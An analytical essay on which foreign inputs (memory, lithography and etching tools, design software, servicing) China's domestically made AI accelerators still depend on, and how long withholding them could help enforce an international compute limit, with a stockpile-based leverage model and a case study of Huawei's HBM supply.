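# Residual dependencies after a rival makes its own AI chips: how long they could help enforce compute limits

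## What a domestically made AI chip still needs from abroad

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known examples, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese ones. No country makes an advanced accelerator alone. American engineers design Nvidia's chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and the factories use Dutch, Japanese and American machines. Since October 2022 the United States has used its place in this supply chain to restrict China's purchases of both accelerators and the equipment for making them. China has responded by building a supply chain of its own.

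If China makes its own accelerators, other states' ability to restrain it by withholding supplies will depend on its residual dependencies, the foreign inputs that a state still needs after it can fabricate its own accelerators. The main candidates are memory, machine servicing, spare parts, components, design software and experienced engineers. These dependencies matter for AI governance because any compute limit, an agreed cap on the AI computing power a state may own, build or use, would need enforcing, and withholding supplies is one of the few means short of force. However, a sanction must do more than harm the target state if it is to enforce a compute limit.

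### Design and the logic die

A "chip" is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. A study of the Ascend line by the research group Epoch AI describes two main kinds. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked vertically beside them, stores the data and feeds it in quickly. Both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries thousands of connections between them.

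Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the logic die's billions of transistors and check the design before manufacture. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists design software and lithography among the points where the chip supply chain depends on a single supplier. The more usual count for design software is three large vendors, two of them American and the third a part of Siemens. Other software turns the design into masks, the patterned plates through which a machine projects light onto silicon. Light blurs at these scales, so this software distorts the mask pattern in advance to make the printed pattern come out right. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out in early 2023, in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, that this software also comes from engineers in the United States.

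A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer in photoresist (a light-sensitive chemical), project the mask pattern onto it, and etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. Other machines implant ions, clean the wafer and measure the result. Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for these machines: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. That figure comes from *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who wants tighter controls. McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably get no further than the 90 nm generation, which first went on sale in 2004. A small group of Japanese companies makes most of the world's photoresist, according to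 SemiAnalysis, and the machines that apply, bake and develop it are all Japanese.

Lithography, the printing step, sets how fine the pattern can be. The governing formula is the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print. For parallel lines, this is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect. k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25.

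Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm. Immersion DUV, the most advanced kind ASML has sold to China, shines 193 nm light through a layer of water, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. At the physical limit, it can print features of about 36 nm in one exposure, or lines that repeat about every 71 nm. TSMC's 7 nm process needs lines every 40 nm, and its 5 nm process needs them every 28 nm. Names like "7 nm" are labels for a generation and don't match any real dimension on the chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print lines that fine in one exposure. Only ASML makes them, and since 2019 the Dutch government, at the US government's urging, has not let it sell any to China.

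Chinese fabs work around the gap by multipatterning, printing one chip layer in several exposures to get finer features than the machine can print at once. In a common variant, self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with thin films, removes the original lines, and then repeats the process. This produces four lines for each original one, and further exposures cut them to shape. For the 28 nm line spacing of a 5 nm process, the machine only has to print lines 112 nm apart. SemiAnalysis put the k₁ required at 0.39, well clear of the limit, and concluded that a state willing to bear the cost could reach 5 nm without EUV.

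Later evidence supports most of that forecast. TechInsights, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), found that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had used DUV to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on a process called N+3. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reported a line spacing of 32.5 nm on the same chip, which is between those of TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes. But narrow line spacing alone does not make a chip dense, and SMIC's transistor density is 38% lower than that of Intel's 18A process and about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin generation.

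Each extra pass in multipatterning takes machine time and has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres. Multipatterning also requires more etching and deposition, and American firms have most of the market for both kinds of equipment. Using it to work around one missing machine therefore increases the need for others.

Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. Yield, the share of manufactured chips or memory stacks that work, falls roughly as e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the density of defects. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies from the same process will. By the same arithmetic, yield would be about 35% for a 400 mm² die and about 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size of each of the two dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C. Actual yields may be higher, since designers can switch off a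 faulty part of a large die and sell the rest, but larger dies would still yield less.

According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's current Ascend 950 on its N+3 process, and Huawei cut each die from about 665 to about 400 mm², probably to protect the yield. So China can fabricate the logic for an accelerator without EUV, even though TechInsights concluded in March 2026 that low yields would keep N+3 from being viable for data-centre chips. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

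### Memory and packaging

Memory is now the scarcer part. To make HBM, a manufacturer thins wafers of ordinary memory to tens of micrometres, etches vertical holes through them, fills the holes with metal and stacks the dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun production, but *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming a source. According to reporting by The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has also told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory.

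A chip designer can avoid the need for HBM in some AI work by using slower memory. One version of Huawei's Ascend 950, the 950PR, appears to use memory closer to the low-power kind found in phones, which China's CXMT already makes in quantity. This memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes in the HBM version. Huawei aims the 950PR at the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic.

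Packaging, which joins logic and memory on the interposer, comes last. It probably gives less leverage over China than memory does, even though its world market is more concentrated, because China can do the work at home. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. The index reflects who serves the world market, and one firm does close to 90% of the world's advanced packaging. But Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades, and they can still import many of the machines they need. According to Epoch AI's survey of tools for the newest bonding methods, US controls cover the equipment that fills the vertical holes with metal and some of the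 equipment that etches them, but not the machines that align and bond the dies, which come from firms such as EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands.

### Degrees of "domestic"

Huawei designed the Ascend 910C and sold it as China's answer to Nvidia, but at least some units contain foreign parts. *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that TechInsights took several samples apart and found logic dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights examined only those samples, and SMIC may well have made the dies in others. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a think-tank report that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend logic dies and that Huawei already had them all. At two dies per chip, that is enough for a million 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained TSMC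 wafers through an intermediary, in breach of US export controls.

The mix has since shifted towards Chinese parts, but some parts are still foreign. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. About half of them (750,000) use no HBM, and about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The remaining 510,000, about a third, depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the US ban or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, so this split is rough.

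Even a chip with only Chinese dies and Chinese memory depends on foreign goods earlier in the supply chain. SMIC prints its dies on ASML machines, which need regular calibration, repair, replacement parts and software support. Chinese toolmakers that hope to displace ASML buy subcomponents, such as lasers, lenses and vacuum pumps, from Japan and elsewhere. A company can truthfully call a chip free of some foreign content at one level of the supply chain while depending on foreign firms at the next. In September 2026 Huawei said its new phone chip had no US-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). That claim is narrower than "domestic", because such a chip could still have been made with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

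Chinese companies also still seek foreign accelerators, and some rent them in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is equal to roughly 760 H100s.

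### The controls already in place

The oldest of the current instruments is the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence that is usually refused. The Commerce Department added the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC in 2020. The list covers only the organisations named on it, and in November 2025 McGuire found that many subsidiaries and affiliates of SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC were missing, and that CXMT was not listed at all. A rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms had taken effect that September but lasted six weeks. Washington then suspended it until 9 November 2026 in a trade deal under which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

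The October 2022 rules went beyond named firms. They blocked exports of certain tools needed for advanced production to anywhere in China. They also blocked exports of all American tools, even ordinary ones, to fabs that make advanced chips, which for logic means the 14 or 16 nm generation and newer. And they barred "US persons", which includes American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting those fabs. American toolmakers responded by ending all on-site and remote maintenance there.

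In December 2024 the US government added HBM to its restricted goods and used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to extend its chipmaking equipment controls to tools made in other countries. Under the FDPR, it claims control over foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. A chipmaking tool built abroad falls under the rule if it contains any US content, or even one chip made with US equipment. McGuire judges that the rule covers practically every tool, since every tool contains chips and nobody makes advanced chips without US technology.

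The same rule exempts goods from 33 allied countries, including the two most important, the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments have their own controls, which match the American ones for the most advanced tools but are weaker elsewhere. As of November 2025, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell less advanced equipment to the restricted fabs, keep engineers on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and supply most kinds of components to Chinese toolmakers. American firms could do none of this. Some DUV machines could also still go to China. Closing the remaining gap therefore depends largely on the allies' agreement. The sponsors of the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, want to secure that agreement or act without it.

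American policy has loosened as well as tightened. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for licensing some advanced chips to China, including a cap on shipments at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The restriction on remote access followed ten months later.

### A measure of leverage

Judging how much pressure each foreign input could bring takes more than a list of inputs. Quantities and months are more useful measures than price. Akimitsu argues that a costlier input barely changes the cost of the finished product when the input is a small share of that cost, and that the real threat is losing the input altogether.

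The scarcest part limits output, because an accelerator needs all of its parts. A factory with logic dies for 100,000 accelerators and memory for 60,000 will ship 60,000. Foreign suppliers could withhold a third of the logic dies without reducing that number, but withholding a third of the memory would reduce it by 20,000. When a designer can substitute a lesser part, as Huawei did with the 950PR, the shortage leads partly to weaker chips instead of fewer.

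Suppose, then, that foreign suppliers cut off the scarcest input. Let S be the stock on hand, u the monthly use, and r the continuing monthly supply from domestic makers, smugglers and countries that have not joined the cut-off. Let T be the month, counted from the cut-off, when replacement supply becomes adequate. Three quantities follow:

- Onset delay = S / (u − r). This is the time between the cut-off and the moment production falls. Each month the factory draws u − r from its stock, and production holds until the stock is gone.
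- Leverage window = T − onset delay, or zero if that is negative. This is the time during which the shortage lasts.
- Depth = 1 − r/u. This is the share of production that disappears once the stock is gone.

If r is as large as u, no shortage ever arrives and the input gives no leverage.

In an invented example, a country holds 1,200 units of an input, uses 100 a month and can still get 40 a month after a cut-off. Its stock covers the monthly shortfall of 60 units for 20 months. Full replacement arrives at month 48, so output is 60% lower for the 28 months in between. If the country had doubled its stock before the cut-off, the stock would have lasted 40 months, and output would have been reduced for only 8 months.

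| Invented case, replacement at month 48 | Stock S | Use u | Continuing supply r | Onset delay | Leverage window | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,200 | 100 | 40 | 20 months | 28 months | 60% |
| Stock doubled | 2,400 | 100 | 40 | 40 months | 8 months | 60% |
| More continuing supply | 1,200 | 100 | 70 | 40 months | 8 months | 30% |
| Use doubled | 1,200 | 200 | 40 | 7.5 months | 40.5 months | 80% |

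Doubling the stock or raising continuing supply from 40 to 70 units shortens the window to 8 months, but the extra supply also halves the depth. Leaks and domestic production therefore hurt the sanctioning states by reducing both the window and the depth. Growth in the rival's chip industry helps them because it uses up the stock faster, so a hoard that looked ample when it was bought may not last.

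The formulas assume that the country keeps producing at its normal rate until its stockpile runs out, but a government that expects a long cut-off would probably ration. Rationing cannot reduce the total shortfall, which is 28 × 60 = 1,680 units in the starting case. It could spread the shortfall evenly over the 48 months, so that output is 35% lower from the start instead of 60% lower later. Replacement supply also tends to arrive gradually, in which case depth shrinks month by month and the end of the window depends partly on what counts as adequate supply.

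Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies is a rough example of how earlier purchases can delay the effect of a supply cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If all of them had been 910Cs, dies for a million chips would have lasted 15 months at that rate, even without any from SMIC.

The measure fits consumable inputs such as HBM and photoresist most directly. A fab does not use up a lithography machine in the same way, so for servicing, S is the stock of spare parts and u is the rate at which parts wear out. Software and engineering skill have no monthly rate of use, so their onset delay is the time until the tools and knowledge already in the country are no longer good enough for the next chip.

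## Three answers to whether leverage survives

The onset delay and the leverage window depend on numbers that can change once a state starts withholding supplies. The rival may work harder on a replacement, and other suppliers may fill the gap. People who have studied the American controls on China disagree about how strong these reactions are. Some think leverage is running out and that using it makes it run out sooner. Others expect it to last, because each input China learns to make leaves it dependent on something further up the supply chain. The dependence could also last but be of little use for enforcing an agreement. Nearly everyone in this debate is arguing about how to keep the United States ahead of China, so their reasoning needs some adjustment before it applies to a compute limit.

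### Leverage ends, and using it speeds its end

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known holder of this view. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he wrote that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Without American competitors, Huawei could have a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Huang made a similar case in Taiwan in May 2025, saying export controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development".

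Huang's argument about finished accelerators also applies to the inputs. A Chinese fab that can buy an American etching machine has little reason to try a less reliable Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker then has less revenue and learns less about how its machine performs in production. Cutting off the American machines gives the toolmaker that customer, and government money tends to follow. China's latest state chip fund, launched in May 2024, has $47 billion.

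That figure comes from *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, a late 2026 essay by Mueller, the director of the Internet Governance Project. Mueller points out that Chinese companies had been willing to buy American chips, and argues that cutting them off helps the Communist Party reach the self-sufficiency it already wanted. He also predicts that the controls can't work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. The controls have so far spread from named firms to machines, then to memory, and now to rented computing power, which fits that prediction.

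The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion about the equipment. Like Mueller, it doesn't sell chips. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the controls have disrupted Chinese access to leading-edge chips and machines, but their main effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese ones.

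Chinese officials have said much the same for years. In January 2025, *Washington's 'reliance on sanctions unlikely to impede China's progress'* (2025), in the state-run China Daily, quoted officials and experts who expected American restrictions only to motivate China to strengthen its self-reliance. These statements carry less weight, because Beijing benefits if foreign governments believe sanctions are futile. The examples can be weak too. That May, a commentary in China Daily (2025) offered the phone maker Xiaomi's new 3 nm processor as proof of Chinese innovation. Xiaomi designed the chip, but SMIC's best process is well short of 3 nm, so the example is better evidence of Chinese design skill than of independence in manufacturing.

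If denial speeds up replacement, selling should slow it down. Huang's argument for continued sales rests mainly on software, because developers who have written and tuned their programs for one family of chips find it expensive to move to another. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), Huang compared Nvidia's position to that of x86 and ARM, two sets of basic processor commands that have stayed in use because so much software depends on them. Patel replied that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones had created no such lock-in in China, and Huang answered that computing is different. In a clip from the interview, transcribed by Ray Data Co (2026), Huang said that if the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". The worry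 is that the best models would come to run best on Chinese hardware, so lock-in would favour Huawei. Huang has also argued that conceding a market as large as China's speeds the country's push toward self-sufficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*.

Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. A bigger problem is that the argument depends on China being willing to buy. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in early 2026, but EconoTimes reports that shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its licences covered. Beijing can therefore end this kind of dependence by refusing the chips,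 if it accepts the harm to its own AI companies.

Huang has also undercut the case by overstating China's progress. In May 2026 he said that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If that were true, sales would have little dependence left to preserve. Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of Huawei's 2026 accelerators depend on foreign memory suggests otherwise.

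The timing of China's drive is also a problem for this view. In CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a senior US official says that China's effort to remove American and allied technology was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before the October 2022 controls. CSIS traces much of that effort to April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The official's remark therefore counts against blaming the 2022 controls in particular, but the earlier cut-off may have spurred the effort. China had already set the goal of making chips at home in its 2015 industrial strategy, before either the ZTE cut-off or the 2022 controls.

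Every accelerator sold also adds to the computing power that a compute limit is meant to cap, and every lithography machine sold can add to it for years. Selling consumables such as photoresist preserves dependence while adding less computing power, because the buyer uses them up, although the buyer can also stockpile them.

### Leverage moves upstream and lasts

McGuire's 2025 testimony to Congress makes the fullest case that leverage will survive. Its starting point is that restricting chip exports matters only while China cannot make equivalent chips itself. China's ability to make them depends on chipmaking machines, which account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab.

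A few firms in friendly countries control those machines. They hold 80 to 85% of the whole market, but in advanced tools for lithography, etching, deposition and mask-making, McGuire puts the share of the five leading firms at 100%. The Dutch and Japanese machines also contain subcomponents that only American firms make.

McGuire then argues that the machines are harder to copy than anything China has copied before. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser at falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The older DUV machines are almost as demanding, because they must keep the wafer and the mask aligned to within a few nanometres while moving them at high speed. Etching machines must stop at the right layer of atoms across billions of features. Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels and batteries, but in 2023 Chinese toolmakers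 had only 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world's. ASML's chief executive has said China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced technology.

Until then, McGuire concludes, China will need foreign machines to build its fabs and foreign components to build its machines. Leverage moves upstream when a Chinese company replaces a foreign machine with a Chinese one that still needs foreign parts.

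The cost figure supports this argument less than it seems to, because an input's share of the cost is a poor guide to the damage its loss would do. The argument depends mostly on how hard the machines are to copy, and the evidence on that has moved somewhat against McGuire. The Chinese share of the equipment market had more than doubled since 2020. The testimony also described Chinese chipmaking as stalled at 7 nm, but SMIC's N+3 process has since gone beyond that. A month after the testimony, Reuters reported that China had a working prototype of an EUV machine. Merien (2025), in *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*, took it as a sign that denying China technology works only temporarily, but noted that analysts expected usable chips from such a machine around 2030.

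Chipmaking machines also matter for longer than chips. An accelerator fails or becomes obsolete within a few years, so banning chips limits what China has now, while banning the machines limits what it can make for years afterwards. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, draws this contrast and calls the machines the source of "lasting leverage". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the MATCH Act, goes further in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026): "Control that equipment, and you control the critical input to China's AI trajectory".

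CNAS also disputes the claim that sales preserve dependence. Foreign toolmakers install and service the machines they sell, and the Chinese engineers who work alongside them learn how the machines behave. CNAS argues that the current trade is therefore already helping China replace its suppliers, and that a ban would end this learning. The strength of the argument depends on how much engineers can learn about building a machine from running one.

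Senior figures in government and industry hold versions of the upstream view. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to America's lead, ABC News reports. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese AI developers. Mueller attributes part of the support for controls to American companies that want protection from foreign rivals.

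The argument also rests on memory. Grunewald and Akula, who both worked on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) that HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. They argue that a chipmaker stuck with old memory will make an inferior accelerator however fast its processor is, and they expect Chinese supply to fall well short of demand in the near term. They also describe the dependency moving upstream to equipment, since CXMT's progress in memory relies on imported machines. One analysis they cite suggests that CXMT's stockpile of equipment will last only through 2026 or 2027.

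Grunewald and Akula also describe a policy of selling a rival finished chips to weaken its chipmakers while denying those chipmakers their inputs. Part of the official reasoning for approving the H200 was that Chinese companies with access to American chips wouldn't want Huawei's inferior ones. Strong controls on HBM would support that plan by limiting what Huawei can make. Huang's case for selling accelerators is therefore compatible with McGuire's case for withholding machines, but only if Chinese companies are free to buy the accelerators.

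### Dependence that lasts but cannot enforce an agreement

No one named so far argues that the dependence will last but be unsuited to enforcing an agreement. That argument has to be pieced together from narrower points, several of them made by people who want tighter controls.

A threat to withhold supplies can hold a state to a compute limit only if supplies continue while the state keeps to the limit and stop if it doesn't. The existing controls aren't conditional in this way. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a goal that would justify controls whether or not China observed a limit. If China expects to lose the same supplies either way, the controls give it no reason to comply.

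The MATCH Act would write the equipment controls into law and stop future presidents from relaxing them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* sees this as an advantage when Chinese negotiators ask for relief, because the administration could truthfully reply that the matter is up to Congress. But the law would also make a compute limit harder to enforce, because a president could not offer to lift the controls in return for compliance. ChinaTalk does expect a president to have some leeway in how strictly the government enforces the law.

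Leaving the controls to the president creates a different problem, because presidents trade them for other things. The suspended rule on affiliates is one example, and Grunewald and Akula add that the government seems to have shelved a plan to put CXMT on the Entity List for similar diplomatic reasons. American policy is also divided. Analysts cited in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected Huang's return in November 2026, 11 days after he resigned, to widen the gap between a White House that wants steady ties with Beijing and an incoming Congress ready to tighten the controls. Because the same supplies are subject to bargaining in several disputes, Beijing would find it hard to know what it would gain by complying with a compute limit.

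The United States also depends on its allies for some of the leverage. Even allied governments that share its concern hesitate to be the first to give up the Chinese market, according to CNAS, and Washington's mixed signals have made the controls look negotiable. Tokyo Electron earns 45% of its revenue in China, and Grunewald and Akula say that extensive Japanese lobbying on its behalf helped keep CXMT off the Entity List in 2024. After the October 2022 controls, the allies took 9 to 11 months to adopt their own, by the Foundation for American Innovation's count, while Chinese firms could stock up. A similar lag after a breach of a compute limit would give the violator most of a year to prepare. The Dutch government already opposes the MATCH Act's claim to control what Dutch companies sell.

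Sources also disagree about how quickly a cut-off would take effect. Some experts think that China's most advanced machines would be inoperable within a year if foreign companies stopped servicing them. ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop running, because the engineers who service the machines in China are mostly local and would stay, and unauthorised suppliers already sell many kinds of parts. The article makes an exception for lithography, where it says a cut-off might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

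Stockpiles further delay the effect of cutting off supply. According to Grunewald and Akula, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of Samsung HBM before the American ban took effect, enough for roughly 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. At Huawei's 2025 rate of production, a full stockpile of that size would have lasted two years. Accelerators already in data centres would also keep running even if the supply of new ones stopped.

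This case is weakest where it depends on present politics staying the same. Governments able to agree on a compute limit would already have changed their relations considerably, and as part of the deal they could rewrite the controls to guarantee supplies to a state that complies. Delay also matters less if a violation would take years to benefit the violator. The objections about stockpiles and allied consent would still apply even under a well-drafted agreement.

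### Where the answers divide

All three camps accept that China still needs foreign inputs, that Beijing is trying to end that need, and that it will probably succeed in time. Even CNAS, despite its confidence in the machines, writes of a "narrow window". Chinese progress alone can't settle the argument, because every side expects some. In 2023 Chinese state media treated the 7 nm chip in a new Huawei phone as proof that American sanctions had failed. CSIS replied that progress can show that controls fall short of their aims without showing that they are useless.

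The positions differ first on how quickly China can replace each input, and on whether a cut-off changes the date. In the previous section's invented example, the stock lasts 20 months and the replacement arrives at month 48, so the leverage window is 28 months. If an immediate cut-off spurs the rival to finish the replacement by month 36, the window shrinks to 16 months. Suppliers could instead keep selling for two years before the cut-off, with the stock staying the same size. If work on the replacement continues regardless during those two years, only 24 months of it remain at the cut-off, and the window is 4 months. If the sales stall that work completely, the window is still 28 months.

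Huang's argument depends on something close to the stalled case, while McGuire and CNAS expect replacement to continue whether or not anyone withholds supplies. The difference matters more for a compute limit than for the present rivalry, because no such limit exists yet and the leverage would have to last until a state had signed an agreement and then broken it. If McGuire and CNAS are right, much of the leverage could be gone by then.

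Past cut-offs are the best evidence on whether denial stops its target or spurs it on, but the two sides cite different cases. McGuire points to the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, which nearly went out of business after the United States cut it off in 2018. Huang points to Huawei, which lost its foreign suppliers but recovered with state help and has since had a record year. Each may be typical of some cut-offs, so the details of each case matter.

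If Dutch and Japanese firms keep supplying most of an input, the shortage comes later and is less severe, even if American suppliers dominate the rest of the market. The upstream view therefore depends on either willing allies or an American government prepared to coerce them. Its supporters mostly concede this, which is why they want the MATCH Act.

The last disagreement is over whether slowing a rival counts as enforcing a limit. McGuire considers it a success in itself if China has fewer and weaker chips. But a compute limit is a cap, so a state already at the cap breaks the agreement with every chip it adds. If a cut-off removed 60% of its new production, the state would still add chips beyond the cap, at 40% of the previous rate.

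## High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a useful first test of how long a dependency lasts because the cut-off has already happened. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the US controls of December 2024 barred exports of advanced HBM to all of China and restricted older kinds by buyer and use. Chinese companies are now running out of the HBM they bought beforehand, and Chinese manufacturers have begun making their own, so events since 2024 give rough dates for both the onset delay and the leverage window.

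### How manufacturers build a stack

A modern HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 layers of ordinary memory (DRAM) on top of a base die that passes signals to and from the processor. The stack's speed comes mainly from the width of that connection. More than 1,000 wires join a single HBM3E stack to the processor beside it, according to the SemiAnalysis study *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). Most of today's leading accelerators use HBM3E, which followed HBM2, HBM2E and HBM3. HBM4 is now replacing it.

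HBM starts as DRAM wafers much like those for phones and servers. The manufacturer makes metal-filled holes in each wafer, called through-silicon vias, to carry power and signals between the layers. It then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back until the vias show through, and adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. The vias take up room, so a wafer switched to HBM holds much less memory, even before any losses. SK Hynix fits 0.296 gigabits into each square millimetre of its ordinary DDR4 memory, but only 0.16 into its HBM3.

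The last step is bonding the layers. Samsung and Micron press and heat them together one at a time. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound, which is faster and carries heat away better. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). But the epoxy has to suit each company's process, and the Japanese firm that makes SK Hynix's supplies it to no one else. CXMT will probably need to work with its own supplier for years to reach high yields.

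Losses multiply because a fault at one step can ruin all the earlier work. If each bond succeeds with probability p, a stack with n bonds survives with probability pⁿ. At 99% per bond, about 92% of 8-layer stacks survive and about 89% of 12-layer stacks. At 95%, those figures fall to 66% and 54%. Real losses in tall stacks are higher than this formula predicts, because misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over several. Patel, Xie and Bennett also think that manufacturers lose more in making the DRAM wafers than in stacking them.

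Losses multiply again when the memory stacks are attached to the accelerator. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight stacks. If each one attached successfully 97% of the time, only 78% of the finished packages would work, and a failed package can waste seven good stacks as well as the logic dies.

### How long the stockpile lasted

Chinese companies had plenty of warning, since US officials had been signalling the controls for nine months. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, estimates that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, about 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. The total is 13 million when other suppliers and shipping routes are included.

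Grunewald and Akula attribute all 13 million stacks to Samsung, counting 6 million that Huawei and Baidu bought earlier plus the 7 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* assigns all 13 million to Huawei. Epoch AI writes that Chinese firms hold "more than 10 million" stacks, but its calculation starts from 13 million and assigns 80% of them, or 10.4 million, to Huawei. The estimates therefore differ mostly in whose purchases or sales they count. They probably aren't independent, because SemiAnalysis had published both the 7 million and the 13 million figures before the other two groups used them.

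Epoch AI's footnotes indicate that Huawei had used most of its share by the end of 2025. At 16 GB a stack, 10.4 million stacks hold 166 million GB. Huawei had built about 300,000 of its older Ascend 910Bs, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail, so building those chips took about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would make another 280,000 910Cs. Some of the memory in the 2025 chips was smuggled, so the stockpile had enough left for 150,000 on top of those.

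Huawei thus entered 2026 with enough foreign memory for about 430,000 chips. At its 2025 rate of 800,000 chips a year, that supply would have lasted until mid-July, and it could have lasted until December if Huawei used it more slowly. The onset delay was therefore about 18 to 24 months. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year, which would have made the delay 12 months.

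These dates are model estimates, since no outsider has counted Huawei's remaining stock, but recent prices suggest a real shortage. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised their prices by 20 to 50% by September 2026 as memory costs rose, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Stan reports that a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

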